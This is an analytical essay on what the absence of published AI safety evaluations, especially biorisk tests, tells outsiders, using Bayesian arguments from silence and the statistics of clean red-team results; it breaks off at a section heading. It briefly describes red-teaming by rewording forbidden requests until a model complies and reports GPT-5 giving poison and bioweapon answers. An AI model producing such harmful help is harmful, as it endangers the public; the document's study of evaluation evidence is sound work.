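# What the absence of published AI safety evidence tells outsiders

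## What silence about safety research can mean

Companies that build advanced AI systems, along with a few government institutes and independent groups, test them for dangers, including catastrophic risks such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI systems. They publish some of the results and keep others private, and some tests are never run. A legislator, journalist or customer who looks for evidence that a particular system is safe will therefore often find none, and must decide what to conclude from that. Probability theory, the economics of disclosure and experiments on how people interpret silence are all relevant to that decision.

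Elon Musk's company xAI gave a clear example of this silence in July 2025, when it released the language model Grok 4. A month earlier, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, had checked what eight developers had published about the risk that such models could help a person with little training build a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each described some tests. Ho and Berg could not find any statement from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had run tests.

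Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out within days of Grok 4's launch that it had no model card, the usual report on a new model's tests. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that xAI had not answered questions about whether such a report existed or would be published. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals", which test whether a model can do dangerous things, but he gave no results. So in mid-July, with the model already on the market, outsiders had to rely on an adviser's word that it had been tested.

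### Who tests AI systems, and what they publish

Developers do much of the testing themselves. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all expanding their work on biological risk in September 2026. Governments have also set up institutes to test models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and reported that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. Independent evaluators do the rest, and some get access before a model's release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity group tested an OpenAI model with the company's biological content filters switched off. The version it tested beat every earlier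 model on three of the group's four knowledge tests.

The methods differ in what they can detect. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with automatic grading. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, includes questions about what went wrong in difficult laboratory procedures. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it do harm or break its rules. A tester might repeatedly reword a forbidden request until the model complies. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Any result from such work that bears on whether a system could cause serious harm is a safety finding.

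When developers release a model, they report their own test results and safety measures in a system card, which many call a model card. Nolan recounts that several leading companies promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish such reports for their most powerful new models. xAI did not join that promise, but in Seoul in May 2024 it signed separate commitments on openness about risk assessments. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks they will measure and what they will do about them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five companies with fuller frameworks than before, but criticizes these for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

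Developers usually publish a policy, a list of tests and a set of scores, but often keep private the material a reader would need to check the scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of recent cards, found that all of them were weak on reporting example test questions and the exact conditions under which developers had elicited the model's answers. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4. In a trial on acquiring bioweapons, people with only the internet scored 25%, and one of Anthropic's thresholds for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement. That would require a score of 125%, and the card included no explanation of the scoring scale. Whole assessments can also be missing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a watchdog's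 complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control.

### Five situations that look the same from outside

Suppose a reader searches for research on whether a certain model could help someone build a biological weapon, and finds none. At least five situations would produce that result:

- Nobody did the study.
- Somebody did the study, it settled nothing, and the result stayed private.
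- The study produced a reassuring finding, one that should lower a reasonable reader's estimate of the risk, and the developer withheld it.
- The study produced an alarming finding, one that should raise that estimate, and the developer withheld it.
- Somebody published the study, but in a place where the reader did not look.

All five are realistic. Developers do skip tests, and sometimes they admit it. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models, which use more computing power on each answer. It wrote in the GPT-5 system card that it had not rerun its safety evaluations on the Pro version because it regarded the ordinary version's results as "strong proxies". It made an exception for biology, where the model was close to the company's threshold for high risk. Without that explanation, readers would not have known why the other Pro results were missing.

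Inconclusive studies are common too, and the best-known one is public. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter protections against weapons misuse. Its stated reason, which Ho and Berg quote, was that "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible. Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous, and it later called the step precautionary. A company less inclined to publish would have said nothing about the same result.

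Withheld findings are harder to document. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former staff, quotes Calvin French-Owen's recollections of OpenAI. He says many people there worked on practical dangers, including bioweapons, and that most of the work is never published. The essay's explanations for unpublished work range from lack of time to fear of bad publicity. French-Owen's account is fairly good evidence that private research exists, but it doesn't show whether the findings were mostly reassuring. Some alarming findings have appeared in press reports. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers from GPT-5 after its release in summer 2025. That account became public about a year later.

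Even specialists can overlook published evidence. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only the ordinary version, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, objected that nobody had published safety tests of what was probably the best system in the world for biological research. A commenter showed them an older statement in which OpenAI referred readers of an earlier Pro release, o3-pro, to the card of the underlying model. They replied by adding a passage from the GPT-5 card, apologizing for not having searched harder and correcting their post. They kept their recommendations, which was reasonable because none of those documents settled whether OpenAI had tested GPT-5.4 Pro itself. Someone who reads only English can also miss tests published in another language. ChinAI, in *CAICT launches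 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, translated a report on tests of Chinese models that a government-affiliated institute had published in Chinese in November 2025.

A developer can be in several of these situations at once. It may have run a benchmark and been satisfied with the score, started an uplift trial that proved inconclusive, and never red-teamed the finished product.

### Three questions that silence does not answer together

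People use silence to judge whether safety research exists, what it found, and how large the risk is. They may confuse these questions, assuming that if nothing was published, no research was done, and that if no research was done, there is danger. A more trusting reader may take the same lack of publications to mean that there is no problem.

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures by nine leading Chinese developers. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm reviewed 857 releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had one by launch day. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813. These figures depend on strict counting rules, which Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026)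 sets out. A company's general statement that it tests its models, such as the one DeepSeek has made, did not count. SemiAnalysis also did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, a rule under which GPT-5.4 Pro would also have counted as a release without a result. The firm warned that finding no result in the documents it had checked did not prove that nobody had run a test.

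Grok 4 shows that the other two questions can have different answers, because xAI eventually published a model card for it. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after launch. It reports that the model scored 60% through xAI's API and 71% in the consumer version on text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.1% for human experts. On a benchmark that tests finding mistakes in biological protocols, the two versions scored 47% and 44%, compared with 38.4% for experts. xAI called biology the "area of highest concern".

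Anyone who believed Hendrycks in July was probably right that tests existed, though this is a little uncertain because xAI did not disclose when it ran the tests in the card. But nobody could have worked out these scores from his statement, which would have been equally consistent with a model that failed every virology question.

The scores did not settle the size of the risk. xAI wrote that they indicated a greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". It added filters for biological and chemical weapons topics, and judged that with its safeguards in place Grok 4 posed a low risk overall. A company has an interest in that conclusion, but independent analysts also hesitate to infer danger from a benchmark alone. Ho and Berg note that a written test gives little evidence of hands-on laboratory skill or access to the equipment a weapon would require. They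 conclude that existing evaluations make the danger plausible but don't give strong evidence for it. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues instead that assessments that rely on the supposed need for unwritten skill may create a false sense of security.

Developers can change a model's safeguards at any time, so a finding about them describes the product on the day of the test. SecureBio runs a public tracker of how models respond to risky biology questions, and it reports in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that scores shifted from one day to the next. Risk also depends on who is using the model and what they want, which even the developer may not know. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic identified about 35 potentially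 concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity but could not say for certain whether any of those users intended harm.

Missing safety research also doesn't necessarily mean that a system is high-risk. Mahajan and the co-author found no safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro and were willing to bet that OpenAI had run nothing as thorough as its tests of the ordinary version. They still thought it highly unlikely that the system posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of the protections OpenAI places around all its models.

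### Weighing evidence with odds

An outsider can still hold an opinion about each of these questions and use a simple rule from probability theory to revise it as evidence comes in. Probability here means how strongly a person expects a claim to be true, given what that person knows, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 80% is odds of 4 to 1.

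Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is a single multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose you think your neighbor is as likely to be home as not, which is odds of 1 to 1, and then you see that her kitchen light is on. In the evening, the light is on 80% of the time when she is home and 20% of the time when she is out. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4, so the odds rise to 4 to 1. If a timer turned the light on every evening, the ratio would be 1, and seeing the light would not change the odds.

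The same evidence can have a different ratio for each of the three questions. Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, was more likely to announce that tests had taken place if they had, so his statement had a ratio above 1 for the claim that tests existed. But he could have written the same sentence about good or bad results, so its ratio was close to 1 for the claim that the results were alarming.

A low virology score is stronger evidence than a high one. Ho and Berg argue that a poor score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little danger, while a high score is ambiguous. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model that could give an amateur real help would beat the experts 90% of the time, and a model that couldn't would still beat them 60% of the time. Beating the experts then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and failing to beat them has a ratio of 10 divided by 40,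 or one quarter. A reader who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to about 27% after a high score and about 6% after a low one. The same formula can be applied to silence, but only once the reader has some idea of how probable silence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

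## When missing evidence counts against a claim

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argued that the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false in many ordinary cases. His proof needs only the rules of probability and a few modest assumptions. People often use the motto to answer an argument from silence. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it against anyone who concluded that there was no intelligent life elsewhere because no signs of it had been found. Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defense secretary, used it in June 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. If the motto were always true, a reader who looked for a company's safety research and found none would have learned nothing.

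### Stephens's proof

Let H be a claim that something exists or happened, such as "a bear visited the cabin last night". Let E be a piece of evidence that someone looks for, such as tracks in the snow. P(E | H) is the probability of finding E if H is true. Stephens assumes that the searcher is not already certain of H. He also assumes that E is genuine evidence, meaning that the searcher is more likely to find it if H is true than if H is false:

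P(E | H) > P(E | not H)

The searcher either finds E or doesn't, so the two chances add up to 1. The chance of finding nothing is therefore 1 − P(E | H) if the claim is true, and 1 − P(E | not H) if it is false. Since P(E | H) is the larger probability, subtracting it from 1 leaves the smaller remainder. The likelihood ratio of finding nothing is then

[1 − P(E | H)] / [1 − P(E | not H)] < 1

and multiplying the odds of H by a number below 1 lowers them. Suppose that a visiting bear leaves visible tracks 90% of the time, and that on 5% of nights without a bear some large dog leaves tracks that look the same. Clean snow has a ratio of 10 divided by 95, or about 0.11. Someone who started at even odds should now think there is about a 10% chance that a bear came.

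Finally, Stephens assumes that these probabilities account for everything the searcher knows. In his example, the searcher shares the cabin with a friend who always covers up bear tracks. Clean snow is then just as likely with a bear as without one, so the ratio is 1 and the snow is no evidence either way. A reader is in the same position with a developer that never releases any test results.

For missing evidence to count against a claim, someone must also have looked for it. A person who never checks the snow will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, so seeing none has a likelihood ratio of 1. Stephens applies this to medicine, where a lack of reports of harmful side effects is not even slight evidence that a drug is harmless if nobody has looked for them. Likewise, if nobody has tested whether a model could help someone build a weapon, having "no evidence" that it could does not suggest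 that it couldn't.

Stephens acknowledges that the proof shows only which way belief should change, not how much. It also doesn't settle what to believe overall, because other evidence may point the other way. And the motto's defenders are right that, in strict logic, failing to find something doesn't prove that it doesn't exist.

### How far silence can move a belief

The size of the change depends mostly on how likely the evidence was to turn up. Write p for P(E | H), and r for the likelihood ratio that E would have if somebody found it. Then P(E | not H) is p/r, and the ratio of finding nothing is

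(1 − p) / (1 − p/r)

Hold r at 10, so that finding the evidence would always multiply the odds by ten, and change only p:

| Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Likelihood ratio of finding nothing | Belief afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 34% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 50% |

As p approaches zero, the top and bottom of the fraction both approach 1, and so does the ratio. In that limit, silence gives no reason to change a belief, however decisive the evidence would have been. The motto is therefore a good approximation for evidence that nobody had much chance of seeing.

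The philosopher Bertrand Russell's teapot is the extreme case. Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to pick out. Nobody has seen it, but nobody would have seen it anyway, so the failure leaves the odds where they were. People who reject the teapot do so because it was absurdly improbable to begin with. (Russell's own interest was in who has to prove what, which is a separate matter.)

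Finding nothing is much stronger evidence of absence after a thorough search. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, asked why archaeologists so readily infer that nobody lived at a site when other scientists distrust such reasoning. He calculated how much finding nothing raises the odds of absence at different chances of detection, allowing a 10% chance that a stray object of the right age would turn up at an uninhabited site. When the chance of detection is 10%, as it might be for the fossils of a rare species, finding nothing multiplies the odds of absence by 1.1. The multiplier is a little over 1.2 for a single walk across the surface of a site, with a 20% chance of detection, and nearly 5 for a careful excavation, with an 80% chance.

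In the early 1930s, the archaeologist Marquet-Krause carried out an excavation of that kind at Et-Tell in Palestine, which most scholars identified with the biblical city of Ai. She reported no remains from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. This convinced many of her contemporaries that the events the Book of Joshua describes there had not happened, and a larger dig thirty years later confirmed her result. Wallach adds that such conclusions apply only to the place searched. For years the lack of older human traces at many American sites supported the view that people had reached the Americas only about 13,500 years ago, until finds at other sites strongly challenged it. Similarly, checking a developer's website gives a reader good evidence about what is on the website and weaker evidence about what exists elsewhere.

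The range from teapot to excavation also helps explain why logic textbooks criticize the "argument from ignorance" so harshly. This argument infers that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the standard textbook examples are weak rather than unsound, and that some have the same structure as uncontroversial inductive reasoning. It also reports an experiment on what affects the strength of such arguments, and Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir later reported further experimental evidence for the probabilistic account. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) extends the approach from evidence to arguments, showing that under certain conditions the lack of a good argument for a claim is itself an argument against it.

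### Earl Warren's ominous sign

On 21 February 1942 Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, testified at a congressional hearing in San Francisco about Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had so far committed no sabotage or espionage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He believed saboteurs were holding back to strike together, as the attackers had at Pearl Harbor. The United States went on to intern Japanese Americans.

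*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, on the Read the Sequences site, takes the exchange from a book by Robyn Dawes and explains why the argument fails. Disciplined saboteurs might well do nothing for a while, but people with no plan for sabotage were even more likely to do nothing, so the absence of sabotage was evidence that none was planned.

There is a more general rule behind this. What a person believes before looking has to be an average of what they would believe after each possible result, with each result weighted by how probable it is:

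P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

If seeing certain evidence would strengthen someone's belief in a claim, not seeing it must weaken that belief. This is because their current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each outcome, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that a sabotage ring exists and a 5% chance that sabotage will occur by February, and would raise the first figure to 50% on seeing sabotage. If none occurs by then, their belief in the ring must fall to about 8%.

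Warren could have correctly drawn the narrower conclusion that, if there was a ring, the quiet made it more likely to be a patient one. Silence can make one version of a claim more probable relative to another while making the claim as a whole less probable. The absence of published research often has this effect.

People on either side of the argument about AI companies can repeat Warren's mistake. A critic might treat a published alarming result as proof of danger, a reassuring one as a whitewash, and silence as a cover-up. The critic's belief would grow stronger whatever happened, so it can't have been reasonable to start with. A trusting reader makes the same mistake in the other direction by taking good results as proof of safety, bad results as proof that the company is responsible enough to catch problems, and silence as a sign that there was nothing to report.

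### Multiplying the steps

Before counting missing evidence against a claim, a reader has to estimate how likely that evidence was to reach them. Historians face the same problem when a chronicle leaves out an event. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) describes three conditions for inferring that the event didn't happen, which John Lange gathered from manuals of historical method in 1966. A surviving document does not mention the event, its author meant to list every event of that kind, and the author could not have overlooked this one. A system card meets the second condition only if the developer set out to report every test. If the developer chose which tests to describe, a reader can't conclude from a missing virology score that nobody ran the virology test.

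Lange's conditions are all or nothing, but most real sources satisfy them only to a degree. Timothy McGrew therefore replaced them in 2014 with a product of three probabilities. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* explains these as the chance that the author would have noticed the event, that an author who noticed it would have recorded it, and that the record would have survived and reached modern historians. If each is 90%, silence raises a reader's confidence that the event did not happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 67%, silence raises it to less than 60%.

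An argument from silence needs more steps when the silence is second-hand. Milstead examines a Victorian argument that an early bishop, Papias, did not know certain gospels, because the later historian Eusebius never reports that Papias mentioned them. That argument requires six steps, three for each man. If each step is 95% likely to hold, the argument raises a reader's confidence in the conclusion from 50% to 79%, but at 60% a step it raises it only to about 51%. Duncan finds the same kind of second-hand inference in the Sherlock Holmes story about the dog that did not bark, where Holmes infers that the dog was quiet because nobody mentioned a bark. Outsiders reason in the same way when they conclude that an AI company has not published something because newspapers have not reported it.

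For AI safety research the natural steps are that somebody studies the danger, that the study detects it, that whoever holds the result releases it, and that the reader notices:

chance of hearing = studied × detected × released × noticed

Each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is an alarming result to be found about a model, that the chances are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and that the reader is certain to notice. The reader then has a 0.168 chance of hearing an alarm and a 0.832 chance of hearing none. If there is no such result to be found, and nobody publishes a false alarm, the reader is certain to hear none. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.83, and a reader who began with a 20% estimate that there was an alarming result to be found should lower it to about 17%.

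If the chance of release rises to 0.9, the ratio falls to 0.50 and the same reader's estimate drops to about 11%. More openness makes the lack of alarms considerably more informative. But even if the developer released everything, the ratio could not go below 0.44, because it might be that nobody ran the study or that a study missed the danger.

Duncan argues against Stephens that a formula can't produce numbers unless someone first puts numbers in. His main example is Paul of Tarsus, whose surviving letters contain no parables, no miracles and no account of a trial. These omissions suggest that Paul knew little about the life of Jesus only if he would have mentioned such things had he known them, and Duncan thinks only an expert's judgment can settle that. Lange had already conceded that historians would have to keep relying on hunches.

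The objection is fair, and it applies with some force to AI companies, since outsiders know very little about the chance of release. But a rough range may be enough. With the other figures as above, raising the chance of release from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the reader's belief in the claim from 19% to 11%. Even without an exact figure, the reader can rule out both a rise in belief and a fall to nearly zero.

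### No alarm and no news

In that calculation, silence meant the lack of an alarming report. Often a reader has heard nothing, good or bad, which can change the result.

In an invented example, a reader initially thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer studied some danger and got a reassuring finding, a 20% chance that it did so and got an alarming one, and a 40% chance that it ran no study. The reader also thinks the developer would release a reassuring finding 70% of the time and an alarming one 20% of the time. The reader then looks for a released finding and doesn't find one.

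| Situation | Belief before | Chance of silence | Product | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring study | 40% | 30% | 0.12 | about 18% |
| Alarming study | 20% | 80% | 0.16 | about 24% |
| No study | 40% | 100% | 0.40 | about 59% |

The products add up to 0.68, which is the overall chance of silence, and dividing each product by 0.68 gives the last column.

Silence lowers the belief that research exists from 60% to 41%. This follows from applying Stephens's proof to the claim "there is a study". Silence is certain if there is no study and less than certain if there is one, so it is evidence against the claim. This holds for any release chances above zero.

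Before looking, the reader thought that any study the developer had done had a one-in-three chance of being alarming. Finding nothing published raises that chance to 57%, because the developer would probably have published a reassuring study. The reader should think it less likely that the developer did any research, but more likely that any research it did went badly.

The reader can raise their overall belief in an alarming study from 20% to 24% without making Warren's mistake. Hearing no alarm lowers the figure from 20% to about 17%, as the step-by-step formula predicts, and hearing no good news then raises it to 24%. Averaged over everything the reader might have heard, the figure is still 20%, because a reassuring study would have lowered it to zero. Someone whom that study would not have reassured has no good reason to become more worried by its absence.

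How silence changes the total depends on how often the developer would release each kind of finding. If it would release alarming findings more than 35% of the time, with everything else unchanged, silence lowers the probability that an alarming study exists. If it would release both kinds of finding half the time, silence still makes it less likely that the research was done, but the share of alarming studies stays at one in three. A company is probably more willing to release good news. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* traces many silences to a conflict between what a source wants people to believe and what it can truthfully tell them. The calculation works for any release probabilities, though, and doesn't assume bad faith.

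Suppose the model is dangerous in 5% of the cases with a reassuring study, 50% of those with an alarming one and 20% of those with no study. Finding no published study then raises the reader's estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to about 24%. This is a small change compared with the large change in the reader's belief about whether research exists, partly because most of the probability has moved to "no study", where the chance of danger is still 20%.

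The example leaves out inconclusive studies, which companies have little reason to publish. Suppose that, before looking, the chances were 30% for a reassuring study, 15% for an alarming one, 15% for an inconclusive one and 40% for no study, and that the developer would release an inconclusive result 10% of the time. The probability that research exists would then fall only to 46%. The more kinds of research a developer tends to leave unpublished, the weaker its silence is as evidence that no research took place.

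### "I would have heard about it by now"

In daily life, people skip these sums and say that if something were true, they would have heard. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg developed this remark into a theory in his 2010 book *Relying on Others* and his 2011 essay *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. His central notion is epistemic coverage, the degree to which a community would have found and passed on a given kind of fact if there were one to find. Someone with good coverage can reasonably conclude from hearing nothing that the thing hasn't happened.

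Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list the five conditions that Goldberg takes to be sufficient for forming beliefs reliably in this way:

- Source existence: there are people in the community whose reports on the subject the listener relies on.
- Reliable coverage: those people would find out facts of this kind and report them.
- Sufficient interval: they have had enough time to do so.
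- Silence: they have in fact reported nothing of the sort.
- Receptivity: the listener would have come across a report if they had made one.

Stephens's proof shows only that silence lowers the odds of a claim by some amount, however small, but silence is much stronger evidence when coverage is nearly complete. Pedersen and Kallestrup describe a situation in which, for a high proportion of claims in some area, a person has evidence for a claim through a source exactly when the claim is true. If that person has no evidence for a claim, the claim is probably false and its denial true, so the person probably has evidence for the denial. In that situation, lacking enough evidence to justify believing a claim is itself enough to justify disbelieving it.

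They also agree with Axel Gelfert that evidence has to spread beyond whoever first finds it, a condition he calls epistemic penetration. A news agency's reporter in the field may know something that never reaches the national papers. Similarly, if a developer's employees investigate and detect a danger but keep it inside the company, outsiders still have no coverage.

Coverage also varies with the kind of fact. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) considers a video in which someone argues that the standard estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles should be 2.45 to 3.98 degrees rather than 2.5 to 4. He thinks a layperson couldn't dismiss the video, because no newspaper would report such a small revision. A layperson can still expect to hear of a change in the broad outlines of climate science. Levy also points out that people can believe they have coverage when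 they don't, and that the two situations may seem the same to them.

An Illinois Times column gives an everyday example of that failure. The columnist told a friend that extreme poverty in the world had fallen sharply over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard about it, but the fall had received little news coverage. The same reasoning works well for a sports fan who has heard nothing about a team trading its star player, because reporters would publish that news at once.

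Epistemic bubbles make the problem worse. A person is in an epistemic bubble when the sources they follow leave out relevant information. Someone in a bubble can use the same words as someone with good coverage, and will feel entitled to dismiss a stray report that could have corrected them because none of their usual sources carried it. Patrick Bondy took up this objection in a 2026 article in *Informal Logic* (summarized on PhilPeople). He was responding to *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby 2021), which treats Goldberg's idea as a special case of Douglas Walton's older theory about when people may close an argument and dismiss a surprising claim.

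The objection shows that feeling well informed isn't enough, but it doesn't refute Goldberg's conditions, because a person in a bubble doesn't meet them. According to *Knowing from not knowing*, a person can gain knowledge from silence if they know independently that they would have heard. The sports fan can point to earlier trades that reporters announced within hours, but the columnist's friend had no comparable record of hearing about slow improvements in poor countries.

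### What an outsider can expect to hear about AI companies

Outsiders track some facts about AI companies well. When a leading company releases a prominent model without its own system card, people notice quickly, as they did with Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They can check whether the document exists without the company's help. A reader who follows the subject would probably hear about it if a well-known developer released its main model with no card at all.

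Coverage of what private tests found is much worse. Usually only the developer knows the results, so source existence and reliable coverage both depend on a party that may not want to report them. Outside evaluators improve coverage of the models they test, and former employees and journalists also help, but irregularly. A finding about one model's score on one kind of laboratory problem is like Levy's small correction to the climate estimate, in that specialists would care about it but most newspapers would not report it.

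SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese releases, but it is hard to estimate from that count how often developers publish the tests they run. They may test most of their models and publish almost nothing, in which case silence about one more release is hardly any evidence that nobody tested it. Or they may seldom test, in which case a reader should have doubted from the start that research on that release existed. Either way, the reader had little chance of hearing about a danger in a typical release, so the lack of an alarming report should not reassure anyone.

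How long a silence has lasted matters more than people tend to allow. xAI published Grok 4's model card about six weeks after releasing the model, so silence in mid-July was weaker evidence that xAI hadn't tested the model than silence in September would have been. Problems inside a company can take longer to emerge, and the ones with GPT-5's answers took about a year. The weight of silence about a new model therefore depends on how long similar news has taken to come out before.

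Even the silence condition can fail. Mahajan and a co-author, for example, overlooked a passage that OpenAI had already published. Receptivity fails for readers who follow only English-language sources. A reader can fix both problems by checking the developer's older cards, the evaluators' own sites and sources in the developer's language. This raises the chance of noticing a published result to nearly 1, but it can't raise the chance that the developer released the result, which was 20% for an alarming study in the worked example.

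## How strong published evidence of safety could be

Nobody could prove that an AI system carries no catastrophic risk. The proof would have to list every way the system might cause a catastrophe, show that each is extremely unlikely across everyone who will ever use the system, and remain true after the developer changes the model or its safeguards. No amount of testing can establish all that. Even developers who tested thoroughly can't publish such a proof, so its absence doesn't help a reader distinguish them from developers who tested nothing.

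Developers can publish weaker evidence, such as clean test results, trials with human volunteers, and arguments that combine several kinds of evidence. A reader can learn something when one of these is missing, but how much depends on how far seeing it would have changed their view.

### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a tester sends a model n dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. Assume that the model fails, meaning that it gives harmful help, at some unknown rate p, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one gives no clue to the next. The chance of a clean run is then

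(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system shows no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what the reader believed before the trials, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

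How much a clean run should change that belief depends on how often the flaw causes failures. A model that never fails is certain to pass 300 trials. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing them all, so a clean run favors "no failures" by about 20 to 1. If the failure rate is 0.01%, the chance of passing is 97%, and the same run favors "no failures" by only about 1.03 to 1. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance of the flaw would lower that to about 1% if the flaw's failure rate were 1%, but only to 19.5% if it were 0.01%.

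A failure rate of 0.01% could still matter a great deal. If people made a million dangerous requests, the model would give harmful help about a hundred times.

### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Every tester has a limited budget, which restricts how strongly a clean result can support a claim of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this limit the evidential ceiling and defines it as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds between "elevated risk" and "acceptable risk" under a fixed testing budget. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and may therefore have a commercial interest in which kinds of testing people value, but the argument is short enough for readers to check.

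Kaur compares a model that fails at an elevated rate p with one that fails at a lower, acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. For the claim that the model is the riskier one, a clean run has a likelihood ratio of

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

This falls as n rises, so the strongest possible clean result comes from spending the whole budget of N trials. For small p the ratio is close to e^(−Np(1 − r)). If a regulator requires a clean result to multiply the odds of elevated risk by some number τ or less, solving for p gives the lowest failure rate at which a test can meet that standard:

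p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is 0.693 divided by 50,000, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is roughly one failure in 72,000 attempts. If the riskier model fails less often than that, even 100,000 trials without a failure can't halve the odds that it is the model being tested.

The derivation is correct, but the boundary depends on the numbers Kaur chooses. Halving the odds is a lenient standard, since a reader who starts at 50% only drops to 33%. Requiring a hundredfold reduction raises the boundary to about one failure in 11,000. A budget of a million trials would lower the boundary tenfold under either standard, and developers who automate their tests might well be able to run that many. Kaur doesn't claim that help with weapons falls below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of how often models give it.

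The table shows Kaur's figures for how often a flawed model would pass a test with no failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100.

| How often the model really fails | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Chance of passing 2,100 prompts | Chance of passing 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
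| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 37% |

Kaur uses these results to defend benchmarks against people who call them worthless. When the elevated rate is 1%, a clean run of 458 prompts cuts the odds of elevated risk tenfold. Kaur adds that, at that rate, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence of safety than a run with one failure. A single failure still favors the safer model, because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts.

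A tester can get much more evidence from a test that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a team of experts would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails in a single attempt, the likelihood ratio is 10 divided by 90, or one ninth. Kaur calculates that an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match this when the elevated failure rate is 0.1%. But if the team would break an acceptable model 85% of the time, the ratio would be only two thirds.

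To know that the experts would succeed 90% of the time, someone has to try their methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, a reader can't tell how much evidence of safety a failed attack provides.

### Why real tests are weaker than the formula

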